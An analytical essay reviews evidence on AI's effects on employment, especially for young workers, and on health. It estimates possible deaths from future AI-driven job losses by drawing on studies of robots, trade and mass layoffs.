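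The 19% compares exposed jobs with a group that was growing, partly because that group took on young people who might otherwise have worked in exposed jobs. It is therefore not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

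The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. The health consequences are hard to guess because most research on layoffs concerns people who had held a job for years, not graduates who were never hired. The closest precedents differ. Young Germans who started out in services instead of robot-heavy factories may have done well enough, but in American counties where a car plant had closed, overdose deaths rose most among young white men.

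Education is the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for why young people's employment has lagged in the most exposed occupations. With no controls, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to 9 points, which is only borderline statistically significant. In a second sample, covering firms observed since 2021, the same control cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

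This may mean that something other than AI hurt graduate jobs, or that AI hurt them because they involve the most work it can do. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap among jobs that do not require a degree, which favours the second interpretation but does not prove it.

The timing of the decline is another difficulty. Frank and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, attribute it to causes that predate generative AI. They also found that after ChatGPT appeared, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed material found their first job sooner and earned more in it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed and unexposed jobs were already on different paths, particularly during the pandemic. But they found that by November 2022 exposed jobs were back at about their earlier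 relative position, so the fall since then is not just a return to normal. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, and this objection is harder to answer.

The payroll study also found that young people's employment fell where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, but not where they mostly use it for help. This would be the best evidence that AI caused the decline, but it relies on the Claude logs that Yin and Ogut criticise. The study's main comparison does not depend on those logs.

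### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measure AI use with surveys rather than exposure scores. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and office clerical work. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared people who took up chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

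One study of chatbot use found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates rule out average changes larger than 2%. The same holds for daily users. Of the workers who saved time with chatbots, 85% spent it on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often for better-paid work.

As in the United States, early-career employment has fallen in Danish occupations exposed to AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard could check which employers had adopted AI, and the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect a larger fall at the workplaces that encouraged it.

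This is the strongest evidence against the displacement account, though it is weaker than it looks. Even at workplaces that did nothing to encourage chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job, so the comparison is between workplaces with more AI use and workplaces with less. A firm could also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, or because it is losing customers to rivals that already use AI. In either case, the decline would show up at a firm that had not adopted AI. The Danish data also end eighteen months before the American data, at a time when the American gap was still widening and AI systems were improving fast.

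Most other studies have found no clear effect on total employment. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. In September, *The Economist* estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, compared with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it, according to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026). American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even if AI caused all 200,000, it accounts for a tiny fraction of all layoffs.

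The clearest losses are among freelancers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites several studies that found lower demand or earnings for freelance writing and translation that AI can easily automate. Most of the employment research would miss these losses, because freelancers do not appear in payroll records and have no employer to lay them off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

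AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but nobody has yet established by how much. There is no good evidence that it has displaced many established employees, the group in which job loss most clearly raises mortality.

### The health of people who work with AI

Health researchers have mostly studied people in work because there are so few displaced workers to study. Some assign each worker the AI exposure score of their occupation. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) did this in Germany, and Duran-Vanegas and Tuda followed their design in Australia in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labour Market Outcomes and Well-Being* (2025). Others ask people whether they use AI. These studies include *AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026), *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) and *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*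 (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Data | Measure of exposure | Comparison | Health result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giuntella, König and Stella | German household panel, 2000–2020 | Score of the person's occupation | Same people over time | No average effect on mental health, slightly better physical health |
| Duran-Vanegas and Tuda | Australian household panel, 2001–2022 | Occupation above the median on Tolan's index | Same people before and after 2016 | No detectable change in physical or mental health |
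| Dang and Huynh | Finnish survey of workers | Uses AI at work | Users matched with similar non-users | Stress more common by 4.4 points |
| Nakavachara | OECD survey in seven countries, early 2022 | Uses AI at work | Users and non-users at firms with AI | Users more likely to report that AI improved mental health (+13 points) and physical health (+9 points) |
| Bather and colleagues | US Census Bureau survey, March 2026 | Number of work tasks done with AI, out of 11 | People who use more and less AI | More loneliness, higher life satisfaction, no detectable link with distress |

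The German and Australian studies have the best designs, because they compare each person with themselves over time. But the German data end two years before ChatGPT's release, and nearly all the Australian data also predate it. The AI in these studies was mostly software that sorted, predicted or recognised things. According to Nakavachara's summary of the German results, any improvement in health seems to have come from less physical strain, as it did with robots.

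In the Australian sample, an average of 99.9% of people in the exposed group were in work, compared with 91.3% of the others. The exposed group is more than half the workforce, and an unemployment rate of one in a thousand is not believable for a group that large, so the method probably put most unemployed people in the unexposed group. Duran-Vanegas and Tuda report that exposure lowered the chance of being employed by 1.8 percentage points. Because almost everyone in the exposed group was working, that gap must come largely from rising employment in the unexposed group. For the same reason, the absence of a health effect is not evidence about people who lost their jobs.

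The study found that employed people exposed to AI became slightly less satisfied with their job security and hours, but felt slightly freer to decide how to do their work. Satisfaction with job security fell by 0.03 of a standard deviation, which is hardly noticeable for an average worker. Satisfaction fell most among casual workers, who have no paid holidays or sick leave.

The Finnish result is larger. Stress rose by 4.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the usual rate, which implies an increase from roughly 17% of workers to 22%. Dang and Huynh found that AI users did more unpaid work and were more absorbed in their jobs, but were no more worried about losing them. The extra work and absorption resemble the faster pace of work that came with robots in European factories. But matching can only account for characteristics that the survey recorded. People with too much to do have an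 obvious reason to try AI, so their workload could explain both the stress and the AI use.

Nakavachara's favourable results come from a survey poorly suited to measuring AI's effect on mental health. Users reported how AI had changed their own mental health, while non-users reported how it had changed that of workers at their company. People can more easily notice an improvement in themselves than in colleagues, so users might report more improvements than non-users even if AI had no effect. The analysis also groups "worsened" with "no effect" and "don't know", so if AI helped some users and harmed others, the results would show only the benefit. The survey covered manufacturing and finance in January and February 2022, and the analysis excludes companies that had not adopted AI.

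The American survey is the most recent of the five and the only one that clearly covers the chatbot era. After weighting to match the population, just over half of its 6,238 workers had used AI on the job. Each standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with 13% more loneliness, or about 3 more lonely people in every 100. The link appears only after Bather and colleagues control for income and other differences. Income matters because richer people are less lonely, and 42% of AI users lived in households earning at least $150,000, compared with 17% of non-users. A single survey can't show whether AI replaced chats with coworkers or lonely people turned to AI.

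Being managed by AI may affect workers differently from using it. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026) studied more than 8,000 employees across the European Union and included software that allocates work or tracks staff in its measure of exposure. Employees with more exposure had slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. A warehouse worker who takes every instruction from a phone app and a lawyer who drafts letters with a chatbot both count as exposed to AI, which may help explain why Rabasa-Martín and Martínez-Jarreta (2026), in *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*, describe the evidence as fragmented.

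I would not expect any of these studies to predict what happens to someone who loses work to AI.

### Fear of replacement

Fear of losing jobs to AI is spreading much faster than job loss itself. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, according to TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*. *The Guardian* interviewed Americans who left white-collar careers that they expected AI to ruin, according to SmarterArticles. One was a software engineer who joined the police, although no employer had displaced him.

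Such fears could damage health even without layoffs. German factory workers' mental health declined slightly as robots spread, and much of that decline seemed to come from worries about job security. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a two-wave survey, published in November 2026, of information-technology employees. Those who thought AI was likely to displace them suffered more burnout, apparently because they overworked to protect their jobs. The effect was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful. Burnout can also make people gloomy about their future, so it may have caused some of the fear of displacement.

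The Finnish and Australian studies offer little evidence of widespread fear among AI users or exposed workers, but their method would miss much of it. They estimate how much worse exposed people fare than unexposed people, so any worry about AI that both groups share cancels out. Such studies could find no effect on mental health even if the whole country had become more anxious.

### Gans's model of meaning at work

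The economist Joshua Gans proposes that a machine can harm workers who neither lose their jobs nor fear losing them. In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), workers value their work because it produces something useful and because their own performance makes a difference. A machine that can do the same task leaves the first reason intact but weakens the second, even if nobody uses the machine.

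Suppose a hospital translator produces a leaflet worth 10 units to patients. Without her, a weaker translator would have produced one worth 4, so she makes a difference of 6. Then a company shows that its machine can translate just as well as she can. Her leaflet is still worth 10, but patients could get one just as good without her, so the difference she makes falls to zero.

This also changes what it costs to employ her. She might be able to earn $30 an hour in a dull job but accept $24 as a translator because making a difference is worth $6 an hour to her. Once the job loses that meaning, the hospital has to pay $30 to keep her. A machine that costs $27 an hour used to be more expensive than she was and is now cheaper, although neither has become better or worse at translating. Losing the meaning in her work therefore makes her more likely to lose the job.

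Pay may not make up for the whole loss. If an existing contract gave her $28 an hour, she was already getting $4 more than she needed to stay. She would bear $4 of the loss before she had reason to quit, and the hospital would have to cover the remaining $2 to keep her.

The developer can charge the hospital up to the cost of the human alternative. That cost has risen from $24 to $30 because the machine made the work less meaningful to translators, so the developer earns more from their loss. An invention can therefore be profitable even if it leaves society worse off. Translators at hospitals that never buy the machine also lose the sense of making a difference, and the developer has no reason to consider that loss. In the abstract of an earlier version, Gans called this a "meaning externality" and distinguished a machine's quality from its publicity. Better quality improves output, whereas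 publicity alone only devalues the human work.

The model shows that this harm is possible under certain assumptions, but it doesn't measure how common the harm is or cover illness or death. People who work mainly for the pay would lose little. SmarterArticles cites a survey of 8,234 adults in four countries in which about a third of workers were motivated by the job itself, so the mechanism might affect a sizeable minority. The article also cites a study of twenty European countries by Nikolova and colleagues (2024), in which a 389% increase in robot use was associated with a 3.5% fall in how meaningful people found their work. Those robots were already in the factories, so the study doesn't test whether a demonstration is enough to cause the harm.

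In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting to AI through hiring rather than base pay. If work exposed to AI has lost some of its meaning, employers do not seem to be paying workers more to make up for it. But pay would also stay flat if the work had lost no meaning. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by asking people how valuable they think their own contribution is, before and after a well-publicised demonstration of AI in their field.

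### No studies of deaths yet

No study of AI exposure and mortality appears to exist. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that epidemiologists do not yet have a framework for measuring a population's exposure to AI or its effects on health. It proposes separating personal exposure, when someone chooses to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, when AI shapes decisions and information that affect people whether or not they use it. Losing a job because an employer adopted AI would fit better under ambient exposure.

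Economists could adapt the robot studies' method by averaging occupations' AI exposure scores in each area, weighted by the area's mix of jobs, and comparing changes in death rates between more and less exposed areas. But the most exposed areas would tend to be cities with many graduates, where mortality differs for many other reasons. Chatbots also reached every country at nearly the same time, so researchers have no obvious equivalent of the European robot data that helped isolate the effect of robots in the American studies.

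The effect might also be too small to detect. About one in 1,000 Americans in their early twenties dies each year. Suppose that AI kept one in 100 people of that age out of work in a heavily exposed area, and that being out of work raised their risk of dying by half, the low end of the increase among displaced men in Pennsylvania soon after they lost their jobs. The death rate for the age group would rise from 100 to 100.5 per 100,000, and ordinary swings in overdose and road deaths would hide the change.

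Any effect of displacement on mortality would show up sooner among older workers, because their death rates are higher. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, finds that workers near retirement hold jobs as exposed to generative AI as those of mid-career workers. The payroll data show no comparable fall in employment in either group.

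## Turning robot estimates into a forecast for AI

Nobody has measured deaths from job losses to AI, so any forecast has to borrow from what happened when people lost work to robots, imports or mass layoffs. The calculation has a simple form:

*extra deaths a year = jobs lost × extra deaths a year per lost job × an adjustment for who loses work and where × an adjustment for policy*

Multiplying the estimated number of deaths by the value of a statistical life gives a cost in dollars. The least certain input is the number of deaths per lost job, because two reasonable ways of estimating it give results that differ by a factor of almost 30.

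### Deaths per lost job

The robot studies give the higher estimate. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers employment in an area by 0.39 percentage points, or 390 jobs per 100,000 adults. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the same increase leads to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and 4 more per 100,000 women, an average of 6. Dividing 390 by 6 gives one extra death a year for every 65 lost jobs in that age group. We call this the *area rate* because it comes from comparing places.

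The area rate assumes that people aged 45 to 54 lost jobs as often as other adults. If they lost jobs twice as often, which is possible because robots mainly replaced middle-aged workers, the rate would be one death per 130 lost jobs. The area rate also assumes that both studies measure robots the same way. If the mortality estimate uses the European measure, the matching job loss is 450 per 100,000 and the rate is one per 75. The statistical uncertainty about job losses alone would allow a rate anywhere from about one per 33 to one per 100, and the mortality estimates add more uncertainty.

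Both inputs describe a lasting change, so the same number of deaths would occur every year. Over twenty years, 65 lost jobs would lead to 20 deaths, which is hard to believe if only the 65 people who lost those jobs were harmed.

Studies that follow displaced workers give a much lower figure. The Pennsylvania men whom Sullivan and von Wachter studied died at a rate of about 4 per 1,000 a year between 1987 and 1993, when their average age was in the late forties. In the long run, displacement raised that rate by 10% to 15%, or one extra death a year for every 1,700 to 2,500 displaced men.

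A different method, using Finnish records, gives a similar number. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2020) found 115 additional deaths over two decades for every 10,000 displaced men, and its 2022 version puts the total at 110. The *worker rate* is therefore about one extra death a year per 1,800 displaced men, averaged over the twenty years.

The Pennsylvanian and Finnish estimates agree partly by luck, because 40% of the Finnish deaths were among the men's partners. The Finnish rate for the men alone is about one per 3,000. The rate among workers also rises with age. By the early 2000s the Pennsylvanian men were dying at more than 10 per 1,000 a year, so the same percentage increase meant about one extra death per 700.

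### Why the area rate is so much higher

Timing explains some of the gap. The worker rate is a long-run figure, but mortality among the Pennsylvania men rose by 50% to 100% just after they lost their jobs, or one extra death a year for every 250 to 500 men. Firms kept installing robots throughout the period O'Brien and colleagues studied, so many displaced workers had lost their jobs recently.

Harm to people other than the displaced workers explains some more. In Finland, deaths among displaced men's partners added two-thirds to the deaths among the men themselves. But this kind of harm seems to have limits. Sullivan and von Wachter found no sign of higher mortality among workers who kept their jobs at shrinking firms, even though the layoffs might have frightened them.

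Each additional robot per 1,000 workers also lowered the pay of people who stayed in work by about 0.77%. Among the Pennsylvanian men, a 1% drop in earnings was associated with a death rate about 0.5% higher. If lower pay caused that difference, the wage cut would raise mortality by about 0.4%, or 1.5 deaths per 100,000 people aged 45 to 54. That is a quarter of the six deaths, and it could occur without any job losses. The true share is probably smaller, because poor health also lowers earnings.

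Another explanation is that employment figures miss most displacement. Someone who loses a factory job and then finds worse work doesn't count toward the fall in employment, but may still die earlier. The studies of NAFTA suggest that this matters a great deal. Finkelstein and colleagues found a rise in mortality per percentage point of employment lost that equals roughly one extra death per 80 lost jobs, close to the area rate for robots. Yet they put the rise in mortality per displaced worker at only 15%.

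Both figures can be right only if far more people were displaced than the fall in employment indicates. A 0.68% rise in mortality across the whole population equals a 15% rise among 4.5% of it, but average exposure to NAFTA lowered employment by only about half a percentage point. The calculation therefore seems to imply about nine or ten displaced workers for each net job lost.

The conversion to displaced workers is unreliable, though. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *The Silk Road of Ashes*, also studied NAFTA and found that mortality at ages 25 to 55 was 2.1% higher in areas with high exposure. They converted this into a 7.3% rise among people who lost their jobs, half of Finkelstein and colleagues' figure. Their conversion implies that almost three in ten people of that age in those areas lost their jobs because of NAFTA, which seems far too many. If the true share was smaller,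 the rise in mortality among those who lost their jobs was larger.

Finally, the area rate may be too high because of bias, most likely from differences in opioid supply between factory towns and other places.

Together, these explanations could easily close the gap. Suppose that there is one extra death per 375 recently displaced workers, that two people lose work for each net job lost, and that deaths among partners add two-thirds to the total. The result is one extra death per 110 net jobs lost, which is within the uncertainty of the area rate. But nobody has measured these quantities for robots, and bias in the area rate could produce the same gap. The area rate is probably too high, and multiplying the worker rate by a net fall in employment probably gives too few deaths.

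### Ten million fewer workers

The number of jobs that AI will eliminate is also uncertain. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050 under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI.

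In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario requires AI to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do, but it does not require employers to adopt AI. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

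If AI progresses quickly, the median economist expects 55.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% in early 2026. If it progresses slowly, the forecast is 59.2%, which is still lower than in 2026 because the population is ageing. Among 270 million adults, the gap of 4.2 percentage points amounts to about 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million. They note that the two scenarios would also differ in other ways, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

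The table applies both death rates to this figure and to two others from the survey. The smallest job loss is the difference between the economists' overall forecast for 2050 (58.3%) and their forecast for slow progress. The largest is based on their pessimistic forecast for rapid progress, a participation rate of 45.5%, which HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports from the survey's detailed results.

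| Forecast for 2050 | Fewer workers because of AI | Extra deaths a year at the worker rate (1 per 1,800) | Extra deaths a year at the area rate (1 per 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' overall forecast | 2.4 million | 1,300 | 37,000 |
| Rapid progress, median | 10 million | 5,600 | 154,000 |
| Rapid progress, pessimistic | 37 million | 21,000 | 570,000 |

Employing 10 million fewer workers would therefore mean between 5,600 and 154,000 extra deaths a year. About three million Americans die each year, so deaths would rise by between 0.2%, which few people would notice, and 5%, which would be a national emergency. This range reflects how little we know and is not a prediction. Its midpoint is no more likely to be right than any other value in it, and the true number could lie outside it.

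The number of additional deaths could even be below zero. The economists' optimistic forecast for rapid progress is a participation rate of 61.0%, higher than their median forecast for slow progress, so AI might not reduce the workforce at all. Even if AI did reduce the workforce, deaths could fall. At the rate that Finkelstein and colleagues found for jobs outside manufacturing in the Great Recession, a loss of 4.2 points would mean about 140,000 fewer deaths a year. This is unlikely if output keeps growing, but Finkelstein and colleagues do expect the direction of future effects to depend on how many of the lost jobs are in factories.

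The fall in the labour force is also an imperfect measure of displacement. Some people would leave by choice, perhaps because their investments had made them rich enough to retire. Others would lose their jobs but keep looking for work, and would still count in the labour force. With robots, about a quarter of the additional people without jobs kept looking. If the share were the same with AI, 10 million fewer people in the labour force would mean about 13 million fewer in work.

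### What comparisons between areas leave out

Even a perfect area rate would be a poor guide to national deaths, because comparing areas removes any effect they all share. Suppose AI raised the death rate by 10 per 100,000 in Seattle and by 4 in Omaha. A comparison would show a difference of 6 and leave out the 4 deaths per 100,000 common to both. Suppose AI also improved medicine and prevented 5 deaths per 100,000 everywhere. The comparison would still show a difference of 6, although the true effects would be 5 more deaths per 100,000 in Seattle and 1 fewer in Omaha.

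Acemoglu and Restrepo use a trade model to include shared benefits, such as cheaper goods, in their estimate of robots' effect on jobs, but no one has built a similar model for deaths.

The forecast therefore applies a local rate, local deaths divided by local job losses, to a national figure of 10 million lost jobs. If benefits elsewhere offset half of the lost jobs but saved no lives, robots would have caused one extra death for every 33 net jobs lost nationally, and the forecast of 154,000 deaths would double. If cheaper goods and higher profits also prolonged lives, the correct rate could be much lower than one death per 65 jobs lost.

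Some harms and benefits would appear only on a national scale. A worker displaced in a declining town can move to a city where firms are hiring, but moving doesn't help if the same occupation is shrinking everywhere. Fear of AI could also damage people's health across the country. But Congress is more likely to act on a national loss of jobs than on the decline of a few car-making towns.

Robots lowered the American employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points between 1990 and 2007. The rapid scenario involves a loss about 20 times as large, which is another problem for the forecast. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that employment and wages may respond differently once robots become widespread enough. Their warning applies even more to deaths, which depend on hospitals, families and public budgets that can absorb a small shock more easily than a large one.

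### Who would lose work, and where

The rapid scenario includes very capable robots, so AI could displace industrial workers as well as the office workers forecasters usually assume it will displace. In that scenario, the economists expect skilled trades and industrial work to shrink from about 13% of the labour force in 2025 to 8% in 2050, while business and analytical jobs stay at about 20%. If they are right, many of the displaced would resemble the workers in the robot studies, and the estimates from those studies would need less adjustment. But the superforecasters expect business and analytical work to shrink too, to 16%, and the AI specialists expect it to fall to 18%.

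Job losses from AI would cause fewer deaths at first if they fell mainly on young people. About one in 1,000 Americans in their early twenties dies each year, compared with about four in 1,000 at ages 45 to 54. If losing work raised both death rates by the same percentage, each lost job would cause a quarter as many deaths among the young as among the middle-aged. For 10 million lost jobs, the range would fall to between 1,400 and 38,000 deaths a year.

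However, displacement may raise mortality by a larger percentage among young workers. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that mortality more than doubled among displaced men under 45 in the second and third years after they lost their jobs. The increase was smaller at older ages, perhaps partly because older men could sooner draw pensions. A person displaced at 25 may also carry the extra risk into middle age, when death rates are higher. In that case, few of the deaths would occur in the first decade, and each early death would mean more lost years of life.

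Education probably lowers the number of deaths too. Graduates live longer on average, have more savings and can do a wider range of jobs. But they also have more pay to lose, and in Pennsylvania mortality rose most among workers who could expect the largest loss of pay. A displaced accountant who finds similar work within a year is probably in little danger. If AI takes over accounting as a whole, similar work would be hard to find, and the accountant's position would be closer to that of a steelworker laid off in 1982.

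AI displacement would also affect different places. Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has ranked American cities by the share of jobs at risk from AI. GlobeSt's *University cities emerge as hidden hotspots for AI driven displacement* (2026) lists San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh among the most exposed. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* compares such places with factory towns that have declined.

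These cities have many employers, so losing one firm does less damage than losing the only car plant in a small town, which should reduce deaths per lost job. This advantage would shrink if AI affected most of a city's employers at once. As with robots, the damage would also spread to other local businesses, because well-paid office workers spend a lot on shops, builders and personal services.

### Speed, safety and drugs

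AI could displace people much faster than robots did, which would probably raise the number of deaths per lost job. Ten million fewer workers by 2050 is a loss of about 420,000 a year, which is about as many jobs as robots eliminated nationally over the whole period from 1990 to 2007.

Other forecasts are faster still. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* puts about 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, with a plausible range that starts at 2.7 million. If all 9.3 million were lost in that time, losses would average at least 1.9 million a year. The index doesn't subtract new jobs from those AI could displace, so it isn't comparable with a net fall in the workforce.

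The speed of change matters because a gradual shift lets people avoid displacement, as most established factory workers in Germany did. Employers and schools need years to steer young people into other work. If AI could do a job soon after someone had trained for it, retraining would be a risky investment.

AI would improve physical safety less than robots did, although Brookings suggests it might make factories safer by monitoring machines and predicting hazards. This difference should hardly change the number of deaths, because the injuries that robots prevented were mostly mild.

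The supply of drugs is harder to adjust for. The spread of fentanyl suggests that each lost job could now cause more overdose deaths than the area rate implies. The worker rate is less affected by opioids, because the Pennsylvania layoffs came before the epidemic. Nobody can know which drugs will be common in 2050, so any adjustment would be a guess.

### Income support and the cost in dollars

The best reason to expect fewer deaths is that AI could make the country much richer, adding far more wealth than robots did. In the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts imply an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. The difference is $11 trillion a year, or about $1.1 million for each of the 10 million missing workers.

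Replacing lost income might prevent much of the long-run harm. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower average pay could account for 50% to 75% of the long-run rise in mortality among displaced men, and less stable pay for another 20% to 25%. If these relationships are causal, fully replacing lost earnings with a steady income would prevent at least 70% of the extra deaths. There would then be at most one extra death a year for every 6,000 displaced workers, or fewer than 1,700 a year if 10 million jobs were lost.

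That estimate is optimistic, because poor health also lowers earnings, rather than only resulting from low earnings, and because money does not replace a routine, colleagues or a sense of being useful. In American studies of unemployment benefits and a guaranteed income, the relief that money brought soon faded.

The money may also go to other people. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. According to HRD, they expect workers' share of national income to fall from 55.5% to 45%. In the survey, 72% of the economists supported retraining, 37% supported a universal basic income, and 14% supported a job guarantee. Retraining does little for people if AI can also do the work they retrain for, so it fits slow progress better than rapid progress.

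If each life is valued at about $6 million to $12 million, as in the research on workplace deaths, the deaths from 10 million lost jobs would cost $34 billion to $67 billion a year at the worker rate. At the area rate, they would cost $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion. People generally pay more to avoid risks as they get richer, so the figures for 2050 should be higher.

Another option is to value each lost year of life instead, as Chicago Booth Review describes for NAFTA. This would give more weight to deaths among the young. NAFTA's deaths could outweigh its economic gains only because those gains were tiny. An extra $11 trillion a year is several times the cost of the deaths, even at the area rate. Whether displaced workers would be better off depends on how much of that money reaches them.

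### A simulation of falling incomes

Some researchers expect AI to make most people poorer, which would leave less money for support. In *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (2025), Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues simulated the Australian economy up to 2050. They argue that AI could start a downward spiral in which people lose work, spend less and so put others out of work.

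The model tracks the population, the number of people who have no job or too few hours, the rate at which people join that group, and capital (machinery and technology, including AI) per worker. As capital per worker grows faster, more people lose work, which lowers wages and total income. AI also makes some goods cheaper, which partly offsets the lost income. The full description is in an earlier version, *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024).

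Between 1995 and 2023, capital per worker in Australia grew by 1.8% a year. The table shows what happens in the model by mid-2050 if capital per worker grows faster than that, compared with what happens if the trend continues.

| Yearly growth in capital per worker | Capital per worker in 2050, as a multiple of 2023 | People with no job or too few hours | Disposable income per person | Ability to buy goods and services |
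|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.9 | +38% | −13% | −7% |
| 7% | 6.2 | +100% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% | 13 | +138% | −32% | −28% |

Occhipinti and colleagues call the 7% scenario "moderate", but in it each worker has six times as much capital as in 2023. In the slowest scenario, the projected fall in what people can buy is so small that there may be no fall at all.

The study's best-known result is that Australia would have to create new jobs at 10.8 times the current rate to keep incomes from falling. The earlier version shows that this figure comes from an even more extreme case, in which capital per worker grows by 11% a year and AI replaces about a quarter of all work.

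These results depend heavily on assumptions. Occhipinti and colleagues chose the curves that link capital to lost work and lost work to wages, and no one has observed an economy in which AI spread this fast. Even without AI, incomes per person fall until 2050 in their model, because they assume that a growing number of people will be short of work. The uncertainty ranges cover only a few of the inputs, and the researchers say that readers should not treat them as confidence intervals.

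A more serious weakness is that the owners of AI do not become richer in the model as AI replaces workers, because the model calculates total income by multiplying the number of people in work by a set of other factors. The gains reach people only through lower prices. But people who own machines that produce far more than before should earn more, and a government could tax that income. The model therefore leaves out the most obvious source of money for displaced workers. It is more useful as a warning about what could happen if that income never reached ordinary people than as a forecast of average income.

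The simulation also cannot forecast deaths. Occhipinti and colleagues were concerned about mental health and suicide, but their model applies a fixed death rate to people without enough work that does not change when they lose their jobs. To estimate deaths, one would still have to multiply the model's job losses by something like the area rate or the worker rate.

### How far experts disagree

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter warning that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). They listed "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and large gains in living standards among the opportunities.

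The letter has four sentences and gives no estimate of job losses or their effects on health. It shows that many prominent economists take the possibility seriously, but it gives no basis for choosing between the rows of a forecast. Its wording is also compatible with the survey by Karger and colleagues, since someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance can reasonably want governments to prepare for it.

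The survey's respondents disagreed widely about the pace of AI. Among the AI specialists, a quarter gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. Superforecasters gave rapid progress an average chance of 13%, and the public gave it 18%. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed in February 2026, so some respondents would probably give rapid progress a higher chance now.

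But Karger and colleagues found that economic forecasts differed more because respondents disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagreed about the pace of progress. Under rapid progress, the economists' combined uncertainty about the participation rate in 2050 runs from 45% to 65%, and the top of that range is higher than today's rate. So even if we knew that rapid progress was coming, the number of lost jobs would still be very uncertain, and the range of deaths per lost job would be just as wide.
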